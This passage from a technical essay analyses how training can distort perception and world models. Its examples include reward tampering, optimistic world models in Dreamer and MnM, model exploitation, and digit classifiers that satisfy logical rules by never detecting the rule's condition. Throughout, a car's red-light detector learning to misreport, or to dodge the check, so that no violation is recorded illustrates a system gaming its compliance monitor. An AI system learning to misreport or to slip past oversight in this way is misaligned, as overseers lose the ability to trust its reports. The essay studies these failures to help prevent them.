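The claim holds because it is only about the agent's incentives, but an inference that Everitt and colleagues draw from it does not. They reason that, since the agent does not tamper with its predictive model, the relationship between states of the world and belief states is stable, and a reward function can in principle learn it. But training can change that relationship without any tampering. They mention that further training may alter the predictive model, but they treat this as a source of inconsistent plans. In their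 account, the model learns to forecast observations, and if that is its only training signal, the reward puts no direct pressure on it. Direct pressure arises when the reward also helps train the model, as in a world model trained to raise the agent's return.

A design that prevents one of these problems can introduce the other. In the tomato experiment, the reward comes from outside the network, so training has no direct route to the agent's perception, but the agent gains reward by standing in the bucket. A belief-based reward can remove that gain, but it puts a learned belief inside the reward, which is the condition for the perception term of the gradient to be nonzero. A designer who adopts belief-based rewards to prevent observation tampering therefore also needs to block the reward's gradient where it enters the beliefs.

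Causal influence diagrams also apply here if the optimiser replaces the agent as the decision-maker and chooses the parameters θ. One directed path runs from θ through the agent's actions to the reward. Another runs from θ through the detector's output and the reported violation to the reward, without passing through an action. If this second path is missing, the perception term is zero. If it is present, the detector may still stay accurate, for instance because labels outweigh the penalty. As with the agent's incentives, the diagram can rule out the pressure but can't establish that it will do damage.

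Most of the designs that Everitt and colleagues recommend for preventing tampering evaluate the future using the present version of whatever the agent might corrupt. A stop-gradient on the detector's output similarly holds the detector at its present value while the optimiser computes the policy update.

A gradient can also teach a system to misreport without the system first having to discover how. The gridworld agent has to make about a dozen moves before it benefits from faking its observations, an agent with a delusion box has to become fairly sure that the box exists, and the boat-race models never found a better strategy because they never tried one. A gradient gives the direction in which to change a report to lower the penalty, even if the detector has never produced the changed report. Weak systems can therefore learn to misreport too. Everitt and colleagues expect tampering incentives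 to matter mainly for systems capable enough to act on them, but the car in the red-light example learns to misreport with only two adjustable numbers.

Isolation, on the other hand, works much better against gradients than against capable agents. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will keep out increasingly capable agents, which may find ways around most defences. The optimiser does not search for ways around a stop-gradient, so blocking every path from the penalty to the detector's parameters works at any level of capability. But the agent could still learn to avoid the penalty through its actions. A car with a frozen and perfectly accurate detector could learn to follow tall lorries through junctions, where it cannot see the light and the check reports no violation.

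## A learned world model trained to raise the agent's return

A world model is a learned simulator in which some agents practise. Unlike a detector, which reports only what is true now, it also predicts what each action will lead to, including whether it will end in a violation. The agent doesn't see the real consequences of its actions during practice, so the model's predictions determine which actions look safe. If training also adjusts those predictions to raise the agent's return (its total reward over an episode), the return can rise because the model predicts better outcomes than the actions would really have.

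### Planning as if success were certain

This optimism can arise from ordinary probability theory, as Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains. The tutorial turns the choice of actions into a question about evidence: given that everything went well, what did the agent probably do? For each time step t it adds an *optimality variable* O_t, which equals 1 if the step went well. The probability of this depends on the state s and the action a through the reward r:

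p(O_t = 1 | s_t, a_t) = exp(r(s_t, a_t)).

Rewards are zero or negative here, so that the result is a valid probability. Let τ be a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions. Among trajectories in which every step went well, the probability of τ is proportional to

p(s₁) ∏ p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) × exp(Σ r(s_t, a_t)).

A trajectory is therefore probable if the world makes it likely and it earns a high reward. When every action has only one possible outcome, the first condition only rules out impossible trajectories, and assuming success favours actions that lead to high reward.

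When outcomes involve chance, assuming success also changes the *dynamics*, the probabilities of what follows each action. Trajectories that went well contain more good luck than trajectories in general. An agent that plans with these altered probabilities values an action at

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)],

where V(s′) is the value of the next state. The exponential lets one excellent outcome dominate the average even if terrible outcomes are far more likely. Levine describes the resulting behaviour as risk-seeking, and traces it to an assumption that the agent can partly control the dynamics as well as its own actions.

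Suppose a delivery robot can run across a busy road or take a footbridge. If it runs, it has a 10 per cent chance of crossing safely, for a reward of 0, and a 90 per cent chance of being hit by a car, for a reward of −10. The footbridge always gives a reward of −3. Running has a true expected reward of −9, so the robot should take the footbridge. This example and its calculations are the author's own.

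If we assume success, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of getting across by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, because a safe arrival is e¹⁰ times as likely as a collision to count as optimal. The true odds of 1 to 9 become about 2,450 to 1, a probability of 99.96 per cent. The value of running rises to log(0.1 + 0.9e⁻¹⁰), or −2.3, which is higher than the value of taking the bridge.

A heavier collision penalty makes the belief less accurate. With a penalty of only 2, the believed chance of getting across would be 45 per cent. As the penalty grows, collisions make up less and less of the trajectories that went well, and the believed chance approaches 100 per cent. The value of running never falls below log 0.1 (−2.3), so no collision penalty can make a bridge with a penalty of 3 look better than running. Raising the penalty weight failed in the red-light example for a similar reason. The detector's report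 fell as the weight rose.

### Holding the dynamics to the truth

Levine's repair forbids the agent to alter the dynamics. Let q be the distribution over trajectories that the agent optimises, made up of believed dynamics q(s′ | s, a) and a policy q(a | s). With the starting state fixed, the following bound holds for any choice of q, up to a constant:

log p(all O_t = 1) ≥ E_q[Σ r(s_t, a_t) + log p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) − log q(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) − log q(a_t | s_t)].

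The two middle terms penalize the agent for false beliefs. The penalty is finite and sometimes smaller than the benefit of the false belief. When the robot believes it has a 99.96 per cent chance of getting across, the penalty is about 2.3, and the false belief removes almost all of the expected loss of 9.

If q(s′ | s, a) must equal the true p(s′ | s, a), those two terms cancel and leave

log p(all O_t = 1) ≥ E_q[Σ r(s_t, a_t) − log q(a_t | s_t)].

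Only the policy remains to optimise. The value of an action becomes Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)], an ordinary average over real outcomes. The last term in the bound rewards some randomness in the policy, so even a sensible robot occasionally runs:

| | Believed chance of getting across | Value of running | Value of the bridge | Probability of running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success assumed | 99.96% | −2.3 | −3 | 67% |
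| Dynamics held true | 10% | −9 | −3 | 0.25% |

The repair requires the true dynamics, which an agent that learns its world model does not have. It must instead choose an objective for fitting the model to recorded experience.

### One objective for the model and the policy

In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) train the world model and the policy on the same objective, which deliberately lets the return change the model's predictions. Researchers usually fit the model for accuracy and then train the policy inside it. Eysenbach and colleagues argue that accuracy is the wrong target, because a model that is right almost everywhere may be wrong in the few states that matter, while errors in states the policy never visits do no harm.

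Their objective is a lower bound on the true return. Here p is the real dynamics, q the learned dynamics, π the policy, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less. Rewards must be positive. For any model and any policy,

log E_{p,π}[Σ γᵗ r] ≥ E_{q,π}[Σ γᵗ r̃],

where

r̃ = (1 − γ) log r(s, a) + log(p(s′ | s, a) / q(s′ | s, a)) − (1 − γ) log(1 − γ).

The middle term is again the penalty for unrealistic predictions. Because p is unknown, Eysenbach and colleagues estimate p/q with a classifier, a network that takes a state, an action and a next state and outputs the probability C that the transition came from the real environment. If the classifier is perfect, C/(1 − C) equals p/q. A transition gets a negative score if the model produces it more often than the real environment does.

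The best model under this objective is still optimistic. For a tighter version of the bound, Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the optimal model generates each trajectory with probability proportional to p(τ)R(τ), the true probability times the return. If the robot's returns are all positive, with 1 for getting across, 0.01 for a collision and 0.5 for the bridge, then running has a true expected return of 0.109, and the optimal model gives it a 92 per cent chance of success.

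The policy is not misled, however, because its objective also includes the classifier term. Ignoring the discount constants, the log return is 0 and the classifier term is −2.2 when the model predicts a safe arrival. When it predicts a collision, the log return is −4.6 and the classifier term is +2.4. Both sum to −2.2, the logarithm of the true expected return of 0.109, while the bridge scores −0.7. The robot therefore takes the bridge, even though its model gives running a 92 per cent chance of a safe arrival. If the policy were trained inside the same model on the plain return, running would have an expected return of 0.92 and the robot would run.

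Training updates the model to maximise, over the next states s′ that it generates,

E[V(s′) + log(C / (1 − C))].

The value V pushes the model to predict good outcomes, while the classifier term keeps those predictions realistic. The return's gradient reaches the model but not the classifier, which learns only to tell real transitions from generated ones. The classifier therefore offers protection similar to an independent checker's, although it tests for realism rather than compliance. It can still make mistakes, and Eysenbach and colleagues warn that the bound can fail when the classifier is not optimal.

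Without the classifier term in this update, only V(s′) would remain. The model would learn to predict the most valuable next state it could represent, regardless of the action or what happened in the recorded data. The robot's model would predict a safe arrival every time. This follows from the formula, but the published experiments didn't test it. They removed the term only from the policy's reward, not from the model's loss.

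### What the joint objective did in practice

The simplest test was a 10 by 10 gridworld in which random moves replaced half of the agent's actions. Eysenbach and colleagues' method reached the goal sooner than Q-learning, a standard algorithm, using the true dynamics. Their agent practised with random moves that tended to lead towards the goal, but both methods were evaluated in the real environment. For this test, they calculated the optimistic dynamics from the true dynamics and the learned values instead of training a network, so the result shows that optimism can speed up learning but not that a trained model becomes optimistic.

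A second gridworld experiment tested the classifier term in the policy's reward. The model had to make the same predictions for whole blocks of nine cells, so it wrongly predicted that the agent could sometimes pass through walls. The policy trained with the term avoided the areas where the model was wrong and reached the goal, while the policy trained without it tried to walk through a wall and failed. In the random-move gridworld, removing the term had little effect and may have helped slightly.

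The term was harmful on simulated robots because it penalised the policy for exploring places the model did not yet predict well. The robot experiments therefore used a version called MnM-approx, which keeps the classifier in the model's loss but trains the policy on the plain reward. It performed about as well as MBPO, a leading method whose model is trained for accuracy, on three locomotion tasks. On a manipulation benchmark, it beat MBPO on all four tasks and a model-free method on two.

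The robot tasks also gave direct evidence of distorted predictions. In one, a robot arm must push a puck, and the learned model showed the puck moving towards the arm before the arm had touched it. In another, the model overstated a running robot's chance of staying upright after tripping. Eysenbach and colleagues show these distortions in visualisations but do not measure how often they occur. Overall prediction error did not always rise. On a drawer-opening task, three of five runs ended with a much lower error than a model trained for accuracy, and the other two failed to converge.

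These tasks are deterministic, so the theory predicts no distortion, because multiplying a zero probability by a return still gives zero. Eysenbach and colleagues explain the drifting puck by the network's limited capacity, which makes a predictable world look random. A model's own uncertainty is therefore enough for the objective to distort its predictions, just as it was the unsure detector that the penalty pushed down in the red-light example.

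MnM-approx combines an optimistic model with a plain reward, the pairing that misled the robot at the road. This seems to have caused no serious trouble in these experiments, and on the drawer task its value estimates were more accurate than MBPO's. But the experimental conditions made trouble less likely, because the agents kept collecting real experience and practised on single predicted steps, which left little room for optimism to accumulate. Longer practice runs lowered performance on the drawer task.

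None of these experiments includes a rule or a safety cost, and a separate network learns to predict the real rewards. If the return included a penalty for collisions, the same update would favour predictions in which pedestrians step out of the way. The model also received the simulator states directly, without a perception module. In *Simplifying Model-based RL*, Ghugare, Bharadhwaj and colleagues (2022) include perception in the joint training. The compact representation of the observations, the model of how it changes and the policy all learn from one lower bound on return. This objective requires the system to be self-consistent, and the method learns at least as efficiently as the best earlier methods. Self-consistency is a weaker requirement than accuracy, because a representation that omits the colour of a traffic light can still be consistent with predictions that also omit it.

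### How Dreamer agents separate the losses

Dreamer agents also practise inside a world model but don't train the model to raise the return. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third generation, DreamerV3, as three networks with separate losses. The world model encodes each image into a compact state, predicts the next state, and learns to reconstruct the image and predict the reward and whether the episode continues. A critic estimates the value of each state, and an actor (the policy) chooses actions. The actor's loss multiplies the log-probability of each action by how much the imagined return exceeded expectations. A stop-gradient blocks backpropagation through that multiplier, and the loss updates only the actor's parameters.

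The world model can be safe even without a stop-gradient. *TransDreamer* (2022) explains that Dreamer can also train its policy by backpropagating from the value through the learned dynamics into the actor. The gradient has to pass through the world model to carry information about how a different action would change the outcome. But the optimiser updates only the policy and the value network in this step, so the world model's parameters stay unchanged even though a gradient for them exists.

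Rewards do influence DreamerV3's perception, because the world model learns to predict them and its prediction errors change its representations. But the loss is lowest when the prediction is correct, whether the reward is high or low. If a recorded collision gave a reward of −10, training moves the predicted reward towards −10, whereas an objective that maximised the return would raise it. Hafner and colleagues stopped either the reward and value gradients or the image-reconstruction gradients from shaping the representations. Across 14 tasks, performance depended mainly on the reconstruction gradients.

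Some recent systems predict safety costs inside such a model. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) adapts DreamerV3 to driving and adds a cost predictor and a safety predictor to the world model, which learns from recorded bird's-eye-view images, actions, rewards and costs. The policy then trains on imagined drives, where it is penalized only for the violations that the model predicts. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies the idea to robots that use camera images to follow instructions. It trains the policy on imagined trajectories under a limit on total cost, and counts a run as a safe success only if the robot completes the task without a collision cost.

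The current version of Dreamer, Dreamer 4, separates the losses more strictly. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). Its world model is a large transformer, the type of network behind most language models. While the policy learns in imagination, the whole transformer stays frozen, and only small policy and value networks on top of it change. The design also prevents the world model's predictions from depending directly on which task the agent is attempting, though they can depend on the agent's actions.

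Updating the whole transformer improved results slightly further but took more compute. Hafner and colleagues note that the prediction losses must then continue during policy training to preserve what the model has learned. The policy loss in this variant contains only the log-probabilities of actions and the sign of each advantage, so the danger is the drift in shared layers described earlier rather than a direct push towards favourable predictions.

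Training data can also make a world model optimistic. Half of Dreamer 4's later training data consists of sequences in which the player completed one of the tasks. Hafner and colleagues exclude that half from the loss that teaches the model how the game behaves, "to avoid optimistic generations". Learning only from successes has the same effect as conditioning on success in Levine's tutorial. If the robot's model learned from an equal mixture of all crossings and successful ones, it would estimate the chance of getting across at 55 per cent, even without any gradient from the return. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes the corresponding failure in policies that imitate high-scoring episodes. These policies fail at a simple gambling task even with unlimited data, because some of those episodes scored well by chance.

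### A policy that exploits honest errors

A world model trained only to match recorded transitions, and not to raise the return, can still be wrong. *RENEW* (2026) describes *model exploitation*, in which the policy finds transitions that the model predicts incorrectly and gets imagined returns that it would not get in the real environment.

If the footbridge is closed, the robot must choose among 20 roads, each with a true 10 per cent chance of a safe crossing. An undistorted model estimates each road's chance from ten recorded attempts, and the robot chooses the road with the highest estimate. The probability that at least one road will show three or more successes is about 77 per cent. When that happens, the chosen road's estimated chance is at least 30 per cent, but its true chance is still 10 per cent. The gap comes from the same selection bias that Wu and colleagues found in cost estimates.

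*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that this possibility is almost unavoidable. It calls a model exploitable if the model and the real environment rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If the small changes that raise a policy's modelled value are not the same as those that raise its real value, some change raises the modelled value while lowering the real one. If they are the same for every policy, the model ranks all policies correctly. So, apart from trivial cases, any model that does not reproduce the true ranking exactly is exploitable, even when the choice is limited to nearly optimal policies. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions.

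A wrong ranking may matter little if the two policies are nearly equal. The paper therefore calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before a model may reverse a ranking by more than ε in both the model and reality. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the model's largest error in the probabilities of what follows any action. The safe planning horizon is

H = ½[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

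If ε is 1, the largest reward possible in a single step, a model with a δ of 0.01 is safe for 11 steps. Reducing the error a hundredfold, to 0.0001, extends the horizon only to 101 steps. Both Dreamer versions discount rewards by 0.997 per step, which gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps. A guarantee over that horizon would require an error below about one in 110,000. Dreamer's states do not meet the theorem's assumptions, so these figures only indicate the scale.

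The formula describes the worst case, and actual losses can be much smaller. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and real returns on a task in which a two-part pendulum must swing upright, using three training runs with ten test episodes each. The differences were small, which the paper attributes to a short prediction horizon and to replanning at every step. One task is not enough to show that exploitation is rare, and Eysenbach and colleagues saw signs of it in MBPO on the drawer task, where a model trained for accuracy produced very large value estimates early in training.

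As with a frozen detector, neither blocking gradients nor freezing the model prevents the policy from exploiting it. The remedies act on the policy instead, through a shorter horizon, frequent replanning, or a penalty for entering places where the model is unreliable. The classifier of Eysenbach and colleagues supplies such a penalty when it is part of the policy's reward, as in the gridworld with blurred walls. When it is part of the model's loss, it limits how far the return can distort the predictions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends keeping a separate safety layer even when a world model helps the agent notice danger earlier.

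Recorded data that the policy did not choose can help distinguish the two failures. On that data, a model distorted by the return should still err towards good outcomes, while an undistorted model's errors should roughly balance, except along paths the policy has learned to take. Collecting real experience on those paths reduces ordinary prediction errors but doesn't remove the distortion, because optimistic predictions remain the best solution under a joint objective even with unlimited data.

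## A digit classifier that satisfies a rule by never detecting its condition

Training can also distort perception in a system that takes no actions and earns no reward. This can happen to an image classifier if its training penalises it for breaking a rule and its own output determines whether the rule applies. A rule of the form "if P then Q" is broken only when P is true and Q is false. A system can satisfy the rule by making Q true whenever P is true, or by never reporting P. The second is called *vacuous satisfaction*. For example, a car that never reports a red light vacuously satisfies "if the light is red, stop".

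### Sixes without labels

In *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They removed the labels from every 6 in the training set and instead supplied the rule that if an image rotated by 180 degrees is a 9, the image is a 6. A rotated 6 usually looks like a 9, so a network that has learned nines from labelled examples should be able to learn to recognise sixes from the rule.

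One network classifies both the rotated image and the upright one. Its classification of the rotated image as a 9 corresponds to the car's detection of a red light, and its output for the upright image corresponds to the car's decision to stop. The compliance check is a loss computed from these two outputs, and its gradient flows back through both into the same weights. Li and colleagues knew the true digit in every test image, so they could measure the misperception directly.

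They trained a small network for 60 epochs (passes through the data) and averaged five runs. They compared their own method with several earlier ways of turning a rule into a loss. Among these were DL2, which builds the loss by adding and multiplying the costs of the rule's parts, and DeepProbLog, which joins a network to a probabilistic logic program. The last two columns cover only the sixes in the test set:

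| Training method | Accuracy on all digits | Rotated 6 not reported as 9 | Upright 6 reported as 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 89.4% | 27.4% | 0% |
| Semantic Loss | 85.5% | 97.0% | 0% |
| DeepProbLog | 88.0% | 78.0% | 0% |
| DL2 | 89.3% | 91.3% | 0% |
| Li and colleagues | 98.8% | 49.7% | 97.7% |

About one test digit in ten is a 6, so a network that recognises every digit except 6 scores about 90 per cent. None of the earlier methods scored higher. DL2 recognised none of the test sixes but satisfied the rule on 91.3 per cent of them, entirely by not reporting the 9.

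The damage barely shows in the accuracy column. The DL2 network scored only 0.1 points less than the network trained without the rule, so it must still have recognised most genuine nines. It had learned to separate them from the rotated sixes, where the rule applied. Labels on the genuine nines did not keep the detector working on the unlabelled rotated sixes. A car's detector could likewise pass every test on labelled red lights and still miss the lights at unlabelled junctions where the car had been driving through.

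### Which half of the rule the gradient changes

Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications*, explain where the pressure comes from. Fuzzy logic lets a statement have any truth value from 0 to 1, which makes it possible to differentiate a rule. Let a be the truth value of the condition and c that of the consequence. The *Reichenbach implication* gives "if P then Q" the truth value

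I(a, c) = 1 − a + ac.

For the car, a is the reported probability of red and c is the probability of stopping. The formula then equals 1 − a(1 − c), which is one minus the expected reported violation in the red-light example. As Li and colleagues describe it, DL2 multiplies the cost of satisfying the rule by denying the condition, here a, by the cost of satisfying it through the consequence, here 1 − c. Its loss is therefore also a(1 − c), and the same derivatives apply:

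∂I/∂a = −(1 − c),  ∂I/∂c = a.

Each derivative matches a logical inference. If the condition looks true, the consequence should be true (*modus ponens*), and if the consequence looks false, the condition should be false (*modus tollens*). Training makes both corrections at once, in proportions set by the current values.

Suppose a = 0.6 and c = 0.1, so the car detects a probable red light but will probably go. The rule's truth value is 0.46. Its derivative is −0.9 for the condition and 0.6 for the consequence, so the gradient pushes harder toward classifying the light as not red than toward stopping. This happens whenever a + c is less than 1.

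The imbalance grows when the gradient reaches the network's raw scores. Multiplying it by the slopes of the S-curves, a(1 − a) and c(1 − c), gives −0.216 for the red score and 0.054 for the stopping score, a ratio of four to one in size. If training continues in small steps with only this rule in the objective, then when the reported probability of red has dropped to 0.05, the probability of stopping is still only 0.17 and the rule's truth value is 0.96. (The arithmetic in this paragraph and the next is the author's.)

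In the digit experiment, no image is labelled 6, so ordinary training on the other digits pushes the output for 6 (c) towards zero. When c is 0.001, even if the classifier confidently detects a 9 (a = 0.9), the rule pushes it to stop detecting the 9 about 100 times as strongly as it pushes it to predict a 6. This probably explains why the earlier methods recognised no sixes. A car that has learned to drive through red lights would have the same problem, because its probability of stopping would be close to zero.

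When the detector is confident that the condition holds and the consequence is already plausible, the gradient mostly raises belief in the consequence. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) gives an example with an image of a chair with an object attached, and the rule that parts of chairs are cushions or armrests. The network assigns 0.9 to "this is a chair", 0.95 to "the object is part of it" and 0.5 to "the object is a cushion". The largest derivative, 0.77, raises belief in the cushion, while the one that lowers belief in the chair is 0.43. Training on the rule therefore mostly has the effect its designer intended, although it also weakens the correct detection of the chair.

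### Ravens, and why denial is usually correct

Denying the condition is often the right correction. Van Krieken and colleagues use the rule "all ravens are black" and suppose that a network classifies an object as a raven that is not black. The object may be black, it may not be a raven, both classifications may be wrong, or it may be a real exception, such as a raven covered in red paint. Non-black things that are not ravens far outnumber ravens, so the most likely explanation is that the object is not a raven.

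The same imbalance affects training as a whole. In most cases the condition and the conclusion are both false (a = 0 and c = 0). The rule is then already satisfied, but the Reichenbach derivative with respect to the condition still has its maximum magnitude of 1. Most of the total gradient therefore pushes the classifier to deny the condition.

Van Krieken and colleagues measured how often these pushes were right. They trained a network on MNIST with labels for only 1 per cent of the images and added rules about pairs of digits, such as "if two images are both zeros, they show the same digit". They used the hidden labels to check each update. They counted a push against a condition as correct if the condition was false, and a push toward a consequence as correct if the consequence was true, weighting each push by the size of its derivative.

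The table sets these measurements beside the pushes at a = 0.6 and c = 0.1, calculated from the derivatives in the paper. Each formula is the one that applies when a is greater than c:

| Implication | Formula | Push to deny condition | Push to raise consequence | Denials correct | Raises correct | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | 1 − a + ac | 0.9 | 0.6 | 99% | 85% | 96.9% |
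| Kleene-Dienes | max(1 − a, c) | 1 | 0 | 97% | 88% | 96.1% |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 − a + c | 1 | 1 | 97% | 3% | 97.0% |
| Goguen | c/a | 0.28 | 1.67 | 97% | 1% | 94.0% |
| Gödel | c | 0 | 1 | none made | 7% | 90.6% |

Training on the labels alone gave 95.0 per cent accuracy. With the Reichenbach implication, 92 per cent of the total gradient went toward lowering the network's confidence that the rules' conditions held, and 99 per cent of that gradient was correct. The rules improved the network mostly by helping it rule out wrong digits for its images.

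A figure of 99 per cent is weak evidence about the cases where the condition is true. Two randomly chosen digits are both zeros about once in a hundred pairs, so a network that always answered no would also be right 99 per cent of the time. The measure adds to the problem by giving most weight to easy cases that barely change the network. At a = 0.01 and c = 0.01, the derivative on the condition is 0.99, but multiplying it by the slope of the S-curve leaves a push of only about 0.01 on the network's score. A safety rule needs a separate count for the cases where the condition holds, as in the digit experiment's column for rotated sixes.

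The two rules also differ in kind. "All ravens are black" describes the world, so an object's not being black is evidence that it isn't a raven. "If the light is red, stop" is an instruction, so a car's failure to stop is not evidence that the light is green. It would be evidence in recordings of careful human drivers, because they stop at red lights. But when a policy still in training fails to stop, the gradient pushes the perception module away from detecting a red light, as if the failure were evidence about the light.

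### Choosing another implication

The five formulas in the table divide the gradient between the two halves of the rule differently, and none is safe for a detector. Kleene-Dienes changes only one half at a time, and at a = 0.6 and c = 0.1 it lowers a, the truth value of the condition. Łukasiewicz applies equal gradients to both halves, and it had the highest accuracy in the table even though only 3 per cent of its gradient on consequences was correct.

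The Gödel implication never changes the condition, so it acts like a stop-gradient on the detector. It was the only one of the five that did clearly worse than Goguen, and both did worse than training without rules. It did badly because it raises the consequence at full strength whenever a exceeds c. If a is 0.1 and c is 0, the network's output indicates that the rule very likely doesn't apply, but the push on the consequence is still 1. Most of these pushes were wrong. A stop-gradient on the Reichenbach implication would be gentler, because its push on the consequence equals a, which is 0.1 here. The Gödel result is therefore evidence against strong pushes from weak detections, but it doesn't show that blocking the gradient is itself a mistake.

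Van Krieken and colleagues propose the *sigmoidal implications*, which pass the truth value of an existing implication through an S-curve. This flattens the gradient where the rule is already nearly satisfied and strengthens it where the network is unsure. With their best setting, the Reichenbach version reached 97.3 per cent. By the formula, its derivatives at a = 0 and c = 0 shrink to a tenth of their former size, which removes much of the imbalance caused by the many cases where both halves are false. However, the S-curve multiplies both derivatives by the same number, so the conflict between them within each example remains. At a = 0.6 and c = 0.1 they become about −2.0 and 1.3, so the push to deny the condition is still one and a half times as strong as the push to affirm the consequence.

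Choosing a different fuzzy implication cannot repair the detector either. By definition, the truth value of a fuzzy implication never rises when its condition becomes more true, so its gradient can lower the reported probability of red or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. If a detector has started to miss red lights, the correction has to come from something other than the rule, such as labels.

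### Dual variables that record how the rule is satisfied

Li and colleagues start from the observation that a single number for the rule's truth does not show which half made it true. They replace DL2's product with a weighted sum. For the digit rule, with each half's cost measured as before, the loss is

S = τ₁a + τ₂(1 − c), where τ₁ and τ₂ are at least 0 and add up to 1.

The weights τ₁ and τ₂ are the *dual variables*. Both start at one half, and training adjusts them together with the network to lower S. The network is satisfying the rule by recognising sixes if τ₂ approaches 1, and by failing to detect nines if τ₁ does.

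At a = 0.6 and c = 0.1, the weighted sum with equal weights pushes by 0.5 on each half of the rule, which is more balanced than the product's 0.9 towards not detecting the 9 and 0.6 towards the 6. The weighted sum also keeps the push towards 6 from fading, which probably matters more. In the product, that push is proportional to a, so it shrinks as the network stops detecting the 9. In the weighted sum it is τ₂ whatever the value of a, so a network that has begun to miss nines can still learn sixes. Li and colleagues also let the weight of the whole rule loss depend on the loss's recent average, so the weight rises as the loss falls and nobody has to choose a fixed value.

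The formula does not favour the true half of the rule. To lower S, the dual variables shift weight to whichever half has the smaller loss. In the example, the loss is 0.6 for denial and 0.9 for recognition, so the weight first shifts towards denial. Li and colleagues prove that once the weights have converged, S equals the smaller of the two losses. In their experiment, the weights nevertheless moved towards recognising sixes. One plausible reason is that denying the 9 in a rotated 6 conflicts with the labels on genuine nines, which look similar, while no labelled image conflicts with calling an upright 6 a 6.

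The network learned to classify sixes, but the detector got worse. It failed to report a 9 in 27.4 per cent of the rotated sixes without the rule, and in 49.7 per cent with the new method. The published percentages imply that about 48 per cent of the test sixes satisfied the rule in both ways: the network classified the upright image correctly, and the detector did not report a 9 in the rotated one. On USPS, a set of digits from American post that the network had not trained on, the detector missed 90.5 per cent of the rotated sixes, up from 81.1 per cent without the rule. Accuracy on USPS was still 80.2 per cent, close to the 82.1 per cent of a network trained with all the labels.

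This is a good trade for reading digits, since nobody needs the network to recognise upside-down sixes as nines. The same trade in a car would let it stop correctly while its detector missed half the red lights. If the driving later got worse, the compliance check would miss many of the violations.

Unlike the digit classifier, the car is also rewarded for breaking the rule. Without labels, its objective becomes rp − λ(τ₁q + τ₂p), where q is again the reported probability of red and p the probability of going. With r = 1, λ = 2 and equal dual variables, the reward for going cancels the penalty on it. If q is 0.6 and p is 0.9, denying red carries the smaller penalty, so τ₂ falls below one half and the car learns to go while its detector learns not to report red. If q is 0.95 and p is 0.8, stopping carries the smaller penalty and the weights move towards it. As before, the outcome depends on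 how sure the detector was at the start. This is the author's arithmetic, and Li and colleagues did not test a task with such a reward.

Their other experiments don't establish how far the method avoids shortcuts. On handwritten formulas, with 2 per cent of the data labelled, it satisfied a grammar rule 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 57.5 per cent for DL2. But the results include only the overall rate at which the rule was satisfied, and DL2 scored very well on that same measure on the sixes.

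### A logic program in matrix form

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, repeated the experiment and added their own method. They write the rule as a small logic program with a variable, z, that signals a violation and must stay false. The program derives z when the rotated image is a 9 and the upright image is not a 6. Each statement, such as "the rotated image is a 9", has its own place in a matrix, and the network's outputs supply the truth values. Matrix operations compute how strongly the program derives z, and the loss penalises any value above zero.

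When the alarm is initially off, the computation for this rule reduces to h = max(0, a − c), and the loss is −log(1 − h). At a = 0.6 and c = 0.1, h is 0.5 and the derivative for each half of the rule has magnitude 2, so training pushes equally hard towards denying the 9 and recognising the 6. Takemura and Inoue note that their operations match those of Łukasiewicz fuzzy logic, which also treats the two halves equally in van Krieken and colleagues' analysis.

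Every training example combined a labelled digit with an unlabelled 6 and its rotated copy, so the rule's condition was always meant to be true. All methods used the same type of network, 10,000 training examples and 5 epochs, and the results are averages over ten runs. NeurASP and DeepStochLog are two further systems that combine networks with logic:

| Training method | Accuracy on all digits | Rotated 6 not reported as 9 | Upright 6 reported as 6 |
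|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 88.4% | 33.0% | 0% |
| Semantic Loss | 76.1% | 100% | 0% |
| NeurASP | 87.6% | 98.8% | 0% |
| Li and colleagues | 83.5% | 96.9% | 0% |
| DeepStochLog | 97.0% | 35.0% | 97.7% |
| Takemura and Inoue | 96.7% | 77.7% | 92.3% |

The method of Li and colleagues, which reached 98.8 per cent in their own experiment, learned no sixes here. The two results are compatible, because 5 epochs on 10,000 images may be too little time for the dual variables to move to the right half. Together they show that the method's success depends on the training conditions, as expected from a formula that doesn't favour the true half.

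Takemura and Inoue's method learned most of the sixes, but its detector missed 77.7 per cent of the rotated sixes, more than twice as many as the network trained without the rule. DeepStochLog did better on both measures, and its detector was almost unchanged. In the reverse task, the nines lose their labels and the rule is that if the rotated image is a 6, the image is a 9. There DeepStochLog recognised 96.2 per cent of the upright nines but failed to report a 6 for 99.0 per cent of the rotated nines, compared with 18.1 per cent without the rule. Takemura and Inoue's method recognised 65.6 per cent of the upright nines and failed to report a 6 for 97.9 per cent of the rotated nines. A system can therefore learn the consequence of a rule while its detector for the condition fails almost completely.

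Takemura and Inoue attribute their results to the one-to-one link between network outputs and logical statements, which in their view forces each output close to 0 or 1. Their formula does not require this, since h is also zero when a and c are both 0.3. NeurASP has the same kind of link but failed to learn sixes, so they conclude that the link is not enough without continuous optimisation. They also caution that they tested only simple logic programs on digits. In other tasks they study networks that satisfy a rule by swapping two concepts, a separate failure.

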